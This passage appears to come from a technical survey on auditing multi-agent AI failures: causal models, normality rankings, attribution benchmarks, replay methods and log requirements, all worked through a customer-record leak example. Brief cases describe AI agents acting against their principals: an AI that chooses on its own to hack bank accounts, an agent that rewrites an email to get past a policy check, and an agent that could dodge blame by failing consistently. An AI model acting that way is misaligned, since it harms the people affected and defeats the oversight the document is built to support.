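The redactor is also a better cause than the reviewer. Leaving the logger aside, if the redactor had redacted the record, nobody would have been in breach, since a reviewer is allowed to pass a redacted file. If the reviewer had blocked the file, the redactor would still have been in breach. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* uses the opposite rule, attributing the failure to the last agent whose job was to catch the error. Ranking the redactor first also depends on counting breaches. An auditor who looked at the reviewer's habits instead might say that a reviewer that passes everything unread is abnormal even on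 a day when the redactor does its job, and would then have no reason to put the redactor first.

In "two fragments", the result depends on whether the agents were permitted or required to release their data. If they were permitted to release it, they were also permitted to withhold it, so withholding is as normal as releasing and each release is a cause. If the company required both releases, the agents could have prevented the identification, separately or together, only by disobeying, so the model counts no act by either agent, and no combination of their acts, as a cause. That is hard to accept as a description of what happened, since the customer was identified from two pieces of data that the agents released, although it would be quite reasonable as a statement that neither agent was to blame.

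The ranking can also clear an agent that broke a rule. Suppose that in "two copies" the first agent was forbidden to send its copy but the second was instructed to send its own. The leak depends on the first agent only in a world where neither sends, and in that world the second agent disobeys. The first agent behaves better there than it actually did and the second behaves worse, so that world is incomparable with the actual one, as with the antidote, and neither agent is a cause. Under the joint test with Halpern-Pearl causation, the first agent would be to blame, which seems the better verdict because it sent a record it was forbidden to send.

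The ranking helps most with omissions. Halpern first excluded the 99 doctors who had no duty to treat Billy by leaving them out of the model. With a ranking, the modeller can include them all. A world in which the assigned doctor treats Billy is more normal than one in which nobody does, and a world in which another doctor treats him is less normal than either, so only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause. Similarly, the auditor could include the dozen other agents that had access to the leaked file and show why they don't count.

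A rule such as "don't cause problems" can't go into the ranking because, as Halpern and Hitchcock point out, the auditor has to know what caused a problem before finding a breach. If a company responded to "two fragments" by forbidding its agents to contribute to identifying a customer, its rule would have the same flaw.

### Logics of agency, counterfactuals and norms

A causal model represents an agent as a variable but does not specify which values the agent could have chosen, what it knew or what it ought to have done. The ranking adds some of this information from outside the model. Another approach is to build a logic that can express all of it.

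Canavotto (2020), in *Where Responsibility Takes You*, starts from stit logic, the logic of "seeing to it that". Logics popular in computer science represent what interacting agents *can* do, but judging responsibility also requires knowing what they actually did, which stit logic can express. Stit logic has trouble when agents don't act independently of one another, as in a chain like the company's. Canavotto therefore adds causal notions, including the but-for and NESS tests, and turns three tests of causal responsibility into operators of the logic. She also gives a meaning to counterfactuals about choices made over time, such as what the sender would have done if the reviewer had behaved differently, whereas in a causal model the modeller has to supply the answer as an equation.

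In the second half of her work, Canavotto treats an action as a transition that changes which norms the agents can still fulfil. This is relevant to a weakness in the contract logic of Kharraz and colleagues, which clears the parties whenever they can no longer comply, even if one of them made compliance impossible. Canavotto's systems can represent different ways in which agents become unable to fulfil all the norms that apply to them.

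The logic of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen has operators for knowledge, belief and intention as well. Let $\varphi$ mean that a customer record leaks, and let $\alpha$ be the sender. One of their formulas is

$$\varphi \land K_\alpha \neg[\alpha]\neg\varphi$$

Here $[\alpha]$ means "$\alpha$ sees to it that" and $K_\alpha$ means "$\alpha$ knows that". The formula means that a record leaked and the sender knew it was not ensuring that no record leaked. It is false in the main case because, for all the sender knew, the file was redacted, in which case sending it would have ensured that no record leaked. If the company lets the sender preview the file, the formula becomes true.

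Whether the sender deserves blame then depends on what it ought to have done. The logic distinguishes an objective ought, which depends on which action was actually best, from a doxastic ought, which depends on which action had the highest expected value given the agent's beliefs. Suppose delivering a redacted file is worth 1, leaking a record is worth −50, and holding a file back is worth 0. Objectively, the sender ought to have held this file back. But if it believed that one unblocked file in a hundred is unredacted, sending had an expected value of $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 50 = 0.49$, so in the doxastic sense it ought to have sent the file. If a leak were worth −200, the expected value would be −1.01, and the sender ought to have held back every file it received. The sender's instructions don't affect these results unless the values include obedience.

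In *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021) deliberately leave duties out and measure responsibility by how far a decision raised the probability of a bad outcome. They also assign no probabilities to what other agents will do, because that would allow excuses they want to rule out. Under their approach, the redactor couldn't excuse itself by saying it expected the reviewer to catch nine in ten of its mistakes, but the sender couldn't cite its instruction either.

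### How people judge causes

Halpern and Hitchcock defend their ranking partly by arguing that people already judge causes this way. They cite an experiment that Joshua Knobe and B. Fraser published in 2008. In its scenario, a receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Participants saw one of two statements and rated it from −3 (completely disagree) to +3 (completely agree). The average was 2.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and −1.2 for the same statement about the assistant, although the shortage depended equally on both.

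J. Sytsma and two colleagues repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller difference, 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. In a version where professors could take pens too, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant had done nothing different. Halpern and Hitchcock take this as evidence that people compare causes with one another. This version is also the closest to "two fragments", where two permitted acts together produce a bad result. Both of its averages were below the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned towards saying that neither person caused the problem, whereas a ranking by norms makes both causes.

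Norms seem to affect blame in the same way when one of the parties is a machine. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies in which a total of 628 participants read about harm in driving, medicine or military decisions, where a human and a machine had each acted autonomously. Participants blamed agents that violated a norm more than agents that conformed, and the effect did not differ between machines and humans. In the third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.

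Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, did find differences between humans and AI. In their basic scenario, a user asks an AI system to make money and it decides by itself to hack bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, fifty participants rated how much each had caused the losses, giving the AI an average of 80 and the user 42. About 160 others read versions that gave the AI more or less freedom. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, the causal ratings reversed, to 62 for the AI and 82 for the user. The gap in blame was wider, at 47 for the AI and 87 for the user. Yet these participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the AI as without the user, so a difference in how much the losses seemed to depend on each can't explain the ratings.

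Next, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. A human who gave the instruction to hack had received 82 for causality, but an AI that gave the same instruction to a human received 56. A human who carried out the instruction received 84, compared with 62 for an AI. They suggest that people see AI systems as less autonomous, which might explain why Meier and colleagues, whose machines acted autonomously, found no such gap. But perceived autonomy can't fully explain the gap, because a human who independently chose hacking as the means still received 93, compared with 80 for an AI.

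In their last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. In the condition where the AI chose the means itself, the user's average causality rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing and nobody had told participants to divide a fixed total. The sender's Shapley share fell similarly when two reviewers replaced the one next to it in the chain.

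Acting last also counts against the sender, because people generally see later events in a chain as more causal. But Carro and Lagnado cite a 2014 study by Reuter and colleagues in which the effect of position almost disappeared when the earlier agent had violated a norm and the later one had not. This is the best available evidence that people's judgments about the leak would roughly match the ranking.

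Norms are not the only influence. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, showed 50 participants 16 simulated car journeys on a grid. A human and an AI shared the driving, each knew about different obstacles, and they always arrived late. Partway through, the human had to decide who would drive the rest of the way. The researchers predicted the human's responsibility from how strongly one would have expected the human to make the other decision and how likely that decision was to get them there on time. Their predictions correlated well with the average ratings ($r = 0.83$), while the time the human had spent driving correlated much more weakly ($r = 0.38$).

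For the AI, by contrast, time spent driving correlated more strongly with ratings ($r = 0.96$) than the counterfactual model did ($r = 0.64$), though ratings of the AI varied little between journeys. Individual participants also differed a lot. Even for ratings of the human, time spent driving was the best of six models for 21 of the 50 participants. Many people seem to use a much cruder rule than any of the definitions above.

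The review in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) shows that earlier results on humans and machines also conflict. In one study of shared driving, people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes. In another study, people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. The review also separates blame from payment, citing a survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

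These experiments are good evidence of how people use the word "cause". That has some practical value, since legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, and an auditor might want to know how a jury or a customer will react to a finding. But the experiments are not evidence of how an audit should proceed, and Carro and Lagnado describe their own work as descriptive, not prescriptive. Halpern and Hitchcock cite research by M. D. Alicke in which people were more likely to judge that someone had caused a bad outcome if they thought badly of that person. An auditor should try to avoid this, and should also try not to rate an instruction as more causal because a human gave it.

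Halpern and Hitchcock give a better argument for using norms, which they take from Hitchcock and Knobe. People look for causes in order to find something to correct, and it usually makes sense to correct whatever broke a rule. This is right about the redactor and the reviewer. But the easiest way to prevent the next leak may be to give the sender its own check, and an auditor who reported only the causes that remain after the ranking would never mention the sender. The auditor can fix this by also disclosing the equations, which still show that the leak depended on the sender.

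### Causes that depend on who wrote the norms

Many people will be uneasy with a definition that lets a company change what caused a leak by editing its agents' instructions, because causation is supposed to be a fact about the world. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that we have no right to single one out. David Lewis called singling out one cause "invidious discrimination" and declined to discuss it.

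Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the causal structure is objective. Once the modeller has chosen suitable variables, there is a correct set of equations, which experiments could in principle test. Judging which event was an actual cause is more specialised and closely tied to moral and legal responsibility, and they see no reason to expect it to be as objective.

That is a coherent position, but it leaves a great deal to the ranking. The leak has one equation, and three reasonable-looking rankings give three different verdicts:

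| What makes a world more normal | Causes of the leak |
|---|---|
| Agents keep their norms | Redactor and reviewer |
| Agents refrain from acting | Sender |
| The run satisfies the specification, whatever the agents do | Redactor, reviewer and sender |

The second ranking matches the philosophical view that omissions are never causes. Redacting and blocking are actions, so worlds that contain them are less normal than what happened, and only the sender did something it could have refrained from doing. Halpern and Hitchcock count it as an advantage that their framework can represent this view and its rivals, but it is also a problem for an auditor who needs a verdict. Halpern worries that normality gives the modeller "too much flexibility", because a suitable ranking can make any claim about causes false.

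He answers that norms have recognised sources. Legislation and contracts set some of them, and negligence law uses the standard of a reasonable person. If a seat belt falls short of the legal standard and breaks in a crash, it can count as a cause of a death. If it meets the standard but breaks under extreme force, the death is attributed to the circumstances of the crash.

This answer is fairly strong for norms written down before the incident. Two auditors with the same rulebook should largely agree on the ranking, and a vendor that disputes it can cite the relevant clause. But nobody has to state in advance which variables belong in a causal model, so the ranking may be less arbitrary than the choice of variables.

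The answer does not cover statistical norms. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) describes the ranking as based on possibly subjective judgements and covering both what is usual and what is right. These can conflict: if the reviewer misses most unredacted files, a world in which it blocks one is unusual, so its failure might no longer count as a cause. Jonathan Livengood raised this problem with Halpern and Hitchcock, using the example of a neighbour who has been asked to water some flowers but is known to be unreliable. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that people would see the neighbour as less of a cause but no less culpable. An auditor should therefore rank worlds only by stated norms, because otherwise a vendor could improve its position by supplying an agent that fails all the time.

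Stating a norm also does not make its author impartial. By requiring both releases in "two fragments", the company ensures that neither agent's act is a cause. It could clear the agents just as easily under the joint test, but the finding that the identification depended on their releases would still stand. An auditor who uses the ranking can limit this problem by adding a variable for the company's decision to require the releases and judging that decision against norms the company did not write, such as data protection law. If the law obliged the company to prevent the identification, a world in which the company required neither release is more normal than what happened. The company's decision is then a cause, and neither agent's release is a cause by itself.

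## What an outside auditor needs to test causes

Someone has to find out what would have happened in each counterfactual the auditor decides to count. In the leak, an auditor can work this out from the equation $K = R \land V \land S$, but real agents have no such equation. Engineers who debug agents have the same problem and have produced most of the research on testing causes in agent runs.

### The decisive error

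Engineers usually look for one step to blame, which they call the *decisive error*. It is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define it formally. Let $\tau$ be a failed run, and let $\tau^{(i)}$ be the run that would have followed if the agent at step $i$ had acted correctly. If $Z$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the decisive error is at step

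$$i^* = \min\{\,i : Z(\tau^{(i)}) = 0\,\}$$

and the agent that acted at that step is responsible. This is the but-for test applied to steps, plus a rule for choosing one when several steps pass.

In the main case three steps pass, those of the redactor, the reviewer and the sender. The redactor's is the earliest, so the redactor is responsible. (The sender's step passes only if a "correct" action is any action that would have prevented the leak. If it means doing what the agent's norm required, the sender had nothing to correct.)

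Other definitions from the same field give different answers. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* uses the step at which failure becomes inevitable, which in the leak is the reviewer's. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses the earliest change to a database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Nothing irreversible happens in the leak until the file is sent, so the equivalent step is the sender's. An auditor who reports "the decisive step" therefore has to state the definition used, because three reasonable definitions lead to three different agents.

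The database definition also handles omissions poorly. Most failures in that study had no decisive action, because the agent had left out something it should have done. Even when the test covered every step, not just database changes, it found a decisive step in only 39 of 257 failures.

In "two fragments", withholding either piece of data would have prevented the identification, so the decisive error is whichever release came first. The order of release is a poor reason to blame one agent rather than the other. In "two copies", no single correction prevents the leak, so there is no decisive error, although both agents broke a prohibition.

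*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to cases where several errors jointly cause a failure and no single correction is enough. It defines the decisive error as the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This doesn't help in the "two copies" case. If the failure is simply that a record leaked, neither correction alone reduces it. If the auditor counts the copies that got out, each correction reduces the failure by the same amount.

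### Finding the error by reading the transcript

The usual test for this task has been Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. Of these, 58 come from a hand-crafted multi-agent system and 126 from systems that an algorithm assembled. Experts agreed on a responsible agent and a decisive step for each run. *Agent-level* accuracy is the share of runs in which a method identifies the right agent, and *step-level* accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step.

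Early results were poor, with a best step-level accuracy of about 14 percent in the original study, according to *Causal Agent Replay*. Results from 2026 are much better, both from Liao and colleagues, who trace how errors spread from step to step, and from newer models that only read the log. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several such models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two of Anthropic's Claude models. The table gives percentages, with the first three rows from Liao and colleagues and the last three from Zheng and colleagues.

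| Method | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted | Agent, algorithm-generated | Step, algorithm-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12 | 4 | 29 | 19 |
| Whole log in one prompt (2025 method) | 48 | 5 | 60 | 16 |
| Tracing how errors spread | 74 | 33 | 67 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68 | 36 | 65 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79 | 39 | 62 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82 | 36 | 67 | 51 |

Small differences between the models mean little. Zheng and colleagues' figures on the hand-crafted data are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that they tested on 28 runs, so a single run would change a score by 3.6 percentage points.

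An auditor who has to name a vendor needs to know which agent caused the failure more than the exact step where it happened. An accuracy of 82 percent in identifying the agent is enough to suggest where to look first, but not enough for a finding of blame, because nearly one finding in five would be against the wrong agent.

A model's internal activations may also contain information that its answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of small open-weight models as the models read the logs. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the right step in 48 percent of the algorithm-generated runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14 percent. An outside auditor could use this method without access to the agents' own models, because the auditor can supply the model that reads the log.

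All these scores measure agreement with the experts, and experts don't always agree with each other. The benchmark in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* labels every step that at least one expert considered a cause of the failure, instead of a single root cause. Three experts each reviewed 289 runs independently, which took about 346 hours in total. Of the steps they marked, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three experts, 27.8 percent by exactly two, and 56.1 percent by just one. Disagreement between experts reached about 60 percent.

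The experts also had to write down what the agent should have done at each faulty step, which helps to explain why they disagreed. In one example, one expert expects the agents to search the web first and another accepts their starting with code, so the two place the failure at different steps. An auditor who has the agents' norms should have less trouble locating the failure. If the company's instructions require a web search first, the auditor can set aside the second expert's view.

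Some researchers avoid expert labels by creating failures whose cause they know. The 12,326 failed runs in *Who&When Pro* come from replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps a run only if the error turned success into failure, which is good evidence that the error was a but-for cause. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one subset the injected error leaves no reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7 percent of the time. A method could therefore score very well on that subset without analyzing causes.

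### Testing the labels by rerunning the agents

A decisive error is defined counterfactually, but most of these methods never test the counterfactual. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, look for the earliest step at which an ideal action would have reversed the failure. Because the ideal action is hypothetical, they have a language model judge this from the log. Several other models check the verdict, but from the same log. Liao and colleagues also ask a model whether repairing a step would have prevented the failure, without rerunning anything.

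A middle course is to let the judge inspect the environment. *Verifying the Verifiers* compares judges that only read the text, judges that can also look through the files, and judges that can run code and tests in a sandbox. The best configuration used the sandbox and came close to the level of agreement between human annotators, but whether running code helped depended on the model. Weaker models tended to blame the task rather than the agent.

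Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, checked the labels directly. They restarted a coding agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs, using an average of 331 continuations per run. They used the share of continuations that succeeded from each point as the agent's chance of success from there. If a step caused the failure, that chance should fall at that step.

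Four language models then read the same runs and gave 188 answers about where each had gone wrong. Only 7 named the step where the chance of success fell most. In 26 answers the model found no mistake. The chance of success didn't fall at 66 percent of the steps named in the other answers. In 43 answers, some of which also belong to that 66 percent, the named step came after the run was already almost certainly lost. The two newest models also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. Human judgement was not obviously better, since the chance of success didn't fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested from a human annotator's labels.

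These results are a strong reason not to base blame on a transcript alone, but they don't show that 66 percent of the labels were wrong. Shen and colleagues compare what the agent did with what it does on average from the same point. If an agent makes the same mistake nearly every time, the chance of success is already low before the mistake, so the mistake barely lowers it. A redactor that never redacts would show no drop at its step, yet correcting that step would have prevented the leak, and an auditor would surely want to report it.

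The auditor can avoid this by inserting the correct action instead of letting the agent choose again. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this in a simulated back office for an online shop. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the exact state before that step, carry out the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times.

They also run a placebo that puts the agent's original action through the same procedure. Without it, an auditor could credit a correction when the agent may just have done better on a second attempt. When the researchers picked steps at random and changed nothing, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded. After subtracting the placebo result, corrections from the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. For 5 of the 62 failures, no model's correction led to a single success.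 Perhaps those runs needed two corrections, as "two copies" does, or the right correction was too hard to find.

In one example, a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries and the agent sent a faulty email about it. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and four or five of five continuations succeeded after each rewrite, compared with one for the placebo. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34 instead, and three of five continuations succeeded, compared with none for the placebo. Both corrections seem to work, so the run has at least two defensible causes. Another model had the agent look up a different order at step 34, and only one continuation succeeded. The result therefore depends on both the step the auditor picks and the action the auditor substitutes there.

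### How Causal Agent Replay works

*Causal Agent Replay* applies the structural causal model to a recorded run in five steps:

1. Record what each agent could see when it acted (its instructions, its tools and all the messages so far), what it did and what came back. Also write a function that scores the outcome, such as 1 for a leak and 0 for no leak.
2. Return to one step, keep all earlier actions as they were, and change something. The auditor can let the agent decide again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the messages the agent sees, or switch to another model from that step on.
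3. Let the agents make every later decision afresh, and repeat this many times, because each continuation may differ.
4. Compare the share of bad outcomes with what happened in the recorded run, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
5. Do the same for the other steps, then choose the *latest* step with an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero. This is the point of commitment.

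The last rule is necessary because letting an agent decide again also gives all the later agents another chance. A harmless step before the redactor's would appear to have a large effect because the redactor would get a second attempt, so an auditor can't identify the cause from the size of an effect.

To illustrate the method with invented figures for the leak, suppose the redactor fails on one such record in five, the reviewer misses one unredacted file in ten, and the sender always sends any file the reviewer has not blocked.

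| Step decided again | Chance of a leak | Fall from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Redactor's | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Reviewer's | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Sender's | 1 | 0 |
| Logger's | 1 | 0 |

The reviewer is responsible because its step is the latest one with an effect. Under the usual definition of the decisive error, the redactor would be responsible instead. The sender has no effect because it would do the same thing again. To see that the leak depended on the sender, the auditor would have to force the sender to hold the file back.

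The reviewer could avoid blame under this test by performing worse. If it missed every unredacted file, letting it decide again would change nothing, and the latest step with an effect would be the redactor's. Ranking worlds by what usually happens had the same flaw. An auditor assigning blame should therefore force each agent to do what its norm required, and let an agent decide again only to learn how reliable it is.

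In "two copies", the method gives an answer where the decisive error does not. Suppose the agents act one after the other and each would break the prohibition one time in ten. Returning to the first agent's step lets both agents decide again, and the chance of a leak falls to $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. Returning to the second agent's step changes nothing, because the first copy has already gone out. The first agent is therefore responsible and the second is not, although both did the same thing.

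The method can also divide responsibility by the Shapley value, which would treat the two agents equally if they were equally likely to break the rule. Tests of the method used only artificial models with known answers. In one, two of three steps jointly caused a failure, and the method gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and the third step a share close to 0. The three shares added up to 0.909, against a correct total of 0.91. This shows that the arithmetic works, but it is weak evidence of how well the method would do on a company's agents, where nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

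### Whether the restored run is the same run

All these tests assume that the auditor can return to a moment in the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show that this assumption can fail without anyone noticing. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tool calls sometimes failed at random, and restored five copies of each. A scripted program replaced the language model, so any difference between copies had to come from the environment.

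The copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they departed from the live run in 9 of those states when 5 percent of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20 percent did. The computer draws its "random" failures from a fixed stream of numbers, and the saved state did not record the run's position in that stream, so all five copies started from the same wrong place. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position, every difference disappeared.

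An auditor must therefore compare restored copies with the live run, or with one rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions from the start, which also matched in all 24 states. Agreement among the copies does not prove that they match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at several methods that rerun agents, including *Causal Agent Replay*, and found none that reported a measured rate of this kind of agreement with the original.

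The differences never changed the final grade in their experiment. Whether such differences matter depends on what the auditor wants to know, as Liu and Lu (2026) also found in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*. They repeated the recorded actions from 71 failed runs in a simulated set of apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random number generator before each interaction, 68 runs matched. But most of the mismatches under the declared settings came from the printed expiry time of a login token, and only four runs were known to end with different data.

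Two reconstructions can also match on every check and then diverge. In one case, the same password reset request got the same reply in both but stored different data, because their random streams had reached different positions. An auditor investigating the leak could ignore a different reset code but not an extra copy of the file. Auditors should decide which differences matter before rerunning anything, and should include differences in anything that the specification covers or that later agents can read.

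Sometimes a run can't be restored. Shen and colleagues reconstructed 70 of 94 runs and dropped the other 24 because they printed values that changed each time. An auditor asked about a particular leak can't switch to another run, as researchers can.

### What the auditor has to obtain

An outside auditor needs four things to run a causal test, but may not be able to get two of them if the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on its provider's computers.

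| What the auditor needs | Who can supply it | What a hosted model may deny |
|---|---|---|
| The environment's state at the step | The company, and any firm that runs its tools | Usually nothing |
| The same version of each model | The model's provider | The version, if the provider has changed or withdrawn it |
| Control of randomness, or enough repeated runs | The provider for control, anyone with access for repeated runs | Control of randomness |
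| An agreed account of what each agent should have done | Whoever wrote the norms | Nothing |

The state of the environment includes the files, databases, messages and permissions as they were when the agent acted, and the hidden items that caused problems for Pakhomov and Nijkamp. The company may be reluctant to hand this over, sometimes for good reason, because it contains other customers' records. The auditor also needs a safe copy of the tools, since a rerun with a working email account would leak the record again. *Causal Agent Replay* currently excludes real tools with side effects.

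The model version matters because a newer model may redact what the old one missed. A rerun with the newer model would be useful for repair but would prove little about the recorded run. If the company runs an open-weight model itself, it can keep the version and give the auditor a copy. With a hosted model, the auditor depends on the provider. Liu and Lu avoided this problem by repeating the recorded actions without calling a model, but that can't show what an agent would have done with a different file.

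Randomness is the clearest example of something an auditor may be unable to control in a hosted model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed, a number meant to fix the random choices. None of the four replies matched the original, whereas all 34 did on a system the researchers controlled. The hosted sample is very small, and the researchers could not tell whether the seed ever reached the model. Mismatches are still to be expected because, as *Causal Agent Replay* explains, a hosted model's output can depend on which other requests the provider processes at the same time, even under settings meant to remove randomness.

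An auditor who can't control the randomness can still repeat the test many times, but this only estimates the probability that the leak would have happened anyway. The Halpern-Pearl definition is about one run, with the random draws that actually occurred. If the leak happens in 3 percent of the reruns after a correction, the auditor can say that the correction would very probably have prevented it, which is enough for most purposes. If it happens in half of them, the auditor can't say whether the correction would have prevented this particular leak.

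The number of runs needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. An auditor needs about 100 runs to estimate a probability near one half to within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. Shen and colleagues consider a run lost once they are 95 percent confident that its chance of success is below 15 percent. By their formula, reaching that confidence takes at least 16 continuations without a success.

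The fourth requirement is a specified alternative to what the agent did, which no technical access can provide. An auditor can't work out what would have happened if the reviewer had acted differently without specifying what it would have done instead. It could have blocked the file, sent it back to the redactor or asked a person, and each might have led to a different result. The obvious choice is the action the reviewer's norm required, which was to block the file. So an auditor who wants to blame agents only for what they caused also needs to know the rules, at least where agents had several alternatives. In "two fragments", the norms permitted both releases, so the auditor has to choose the alternative on some other basis.

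If the company won't release its systems, it could run the tests itself on the auditor's instructions. The auditor would be relying on the party under investigation, but could limit the risk by choosing the replacement actions and asking for an unchanged rerun to compare with the record. If the company refuses that too, an auditor who follows Blackstone consistency will blame the company's agents less. The company therefore has little reason to cooperate unless the law or a contract requires it.

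An auditor should also check whether a rerun is necessary. The main case hardly needs one. If the redactor had redacted the record, there would have been no unredacted file from which the later agents could leak the customer's identity. Blocking the file would also have been enough if the program that sends files can't open a blocked one, which the auditor can establish by reading the program. The "Two copies" case is just as easy to settle, because the trace shows two separate dispatches, each sufficient to cause the leak. Reruns become necessary when the answer depends on how an agent would have responded, for example if the sender could override a block or the reviewer could ask the redactor to try again.

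### The number of reruns for Shapley shares

Dividing the blame costs much more than finding the causes. To test whether each of $n$ agents made a difference, the auditor needs one batch of reruns per agent. Shapley shares need one batch for each of the $2^n$ groups that the agents can form. With $K$ reruns per batch, the total is

$$K \times 2^n$$

The next table assumes 100 reruns per batch. The last column uses the shortcut in *Causal Agent Replay*, which samples some of the orders in which agents could join instead of covering every group. Each order passes through $n + 1$ groups, from none of the agents to all of them, so 50 orders take $50 \times (n+1) \times 100$ reruns.

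| Agents | One batch per agent | Every group | 50 sampled orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 1,600 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 102,400 | 55,000 |
| 20 | 2,000 | about 105 million | 105,000 |

The auditor should test all 16 groups when there are four agents, but with 20 agents, sampling is the only realistic option. The shares are then estimates, and whoever has to pay the largest share can be expected to dispute the margin of error. *Causal Agent Replay* makes that margin more accurate by running a group again whenever it comes up in another order. Reusing the earlier result would take less computation but would make the shares look more certain than they are.

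The method as published divides credit among steps, and a run can easily have dozens. The auditor can reduce the number by treating all of one agent's steps as a unit, or all of one vendor's agents if the vendors are to split the bill. The auditor can also exclude agents that broke no rule. In the leak, that removes the sender and cuts the number of groups from 16 to 8.

An auditor who knows how the outcome depends on the agents' actions does not need the reruns. For example, the shares of 1/3 for the redactor, the reviewer and the sender came from the equation for $K$ alone. If nobody can predict how the agents would respond, the auditor must do the reruns to find the shares.

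## What an outside auditor needs to test breaches

An auditor who only wants to know which agents broke a rule can in principle work from records alone, without reruns, so nobody has to restore the company's systems or supply an old version of a model. But an outsider needs records that contain the right details, a copy of the norms that applied at the time, and some reason to believe both.

### The five parts of a verdict

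Nian and colleagues write a complete audit verdict as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

| Part | What the auditor establishes | In the leak |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | The action under audit | What the reviewer did with the file |
| $c$ | The context of the action | Any earlier attempts, retries and approvals |
| $\nu$ | Whether the action complied with a stated rule | Whether the reviewer let an unredacted file through |
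| $r$ | The responsible component, or the chain behind it | The reviewer, and whoever runs or supplied it |
| $\sigma$ | What protects the record from alteration | Whether the company could have edited the reviewer's entry |

A record can be good enough to test some of these parts but useless for others. In one example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites the email and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, the auditor can't tell whether the agent worked around the check or never triggered it.

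Counting entries is a poor test of a log, because a log can list every tool call and still omit the inputs and results an auditor needs to reconstruct any of those calls.

### One missing field

Checking a rule against a record has three possible results. The agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough to decide. Nian and colleagues call the last result undecidable. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields needed to check a rule $\pi$, and let $\hat F$ be the set of fields that the auditor can recover from the relevant steps in the record $\mathcal{L}$. If even one required field is missing from all of those steps, the rule is undecidable:

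$$F_\pi \not\subseteq \hat F \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$$

The proof is short because a decidable rule is defined as one whose required fields are all in the record. The practical consequence is still serious, because if a log has no field for approvals, nobody can check any rule about approvals in any run, however many events the log contains.

To check whether the reviewer breached its norm, the auditor needs to know if the file was unredacted when it arrived and if the reviewer blocked it. Suppose the log includes the file the reviewer opened but has no field for the reviewer's decision. The auditor can show that an unredacted file reached the reviewer and later left the company. This doesn't prove a breach, because the reviewer may have blocked the file and the sender may have sent it anyway.

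The same proposition is too strict for the sender's norm, which it treats as undecidable because that norm also refers to blocking. The sender had to send every file that the reviewer had not blocked, and it sent this one, so it complied whether or not the reviewer blocked the file. The missing field would matter only for a file that the sender held back. An auditor should therefore try every possible value of a missing field before calling a norm undecidable, and can reach a verdict if every value gives the same result. Knowledge of the software can also help. If the program that sends files can't open a blocked one, the reviewer can't have blocked the file that leaked.

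Omissions are harder to prove from a log than actions. If the company logs only the files that the reviewer blocks, a missing entry could mean that the reviewer let the file through or that the log lost the entry. Nian and colleagues consider this an open problem and suggest marking the start and end of each phase of a run. The company could also require the reviewer to enter "blocked" or "passed" for every file, so that gaps are visible. The logger is an exception because its duty was to make the entry, so a missing entry is itself the breach unless someone deleted it.

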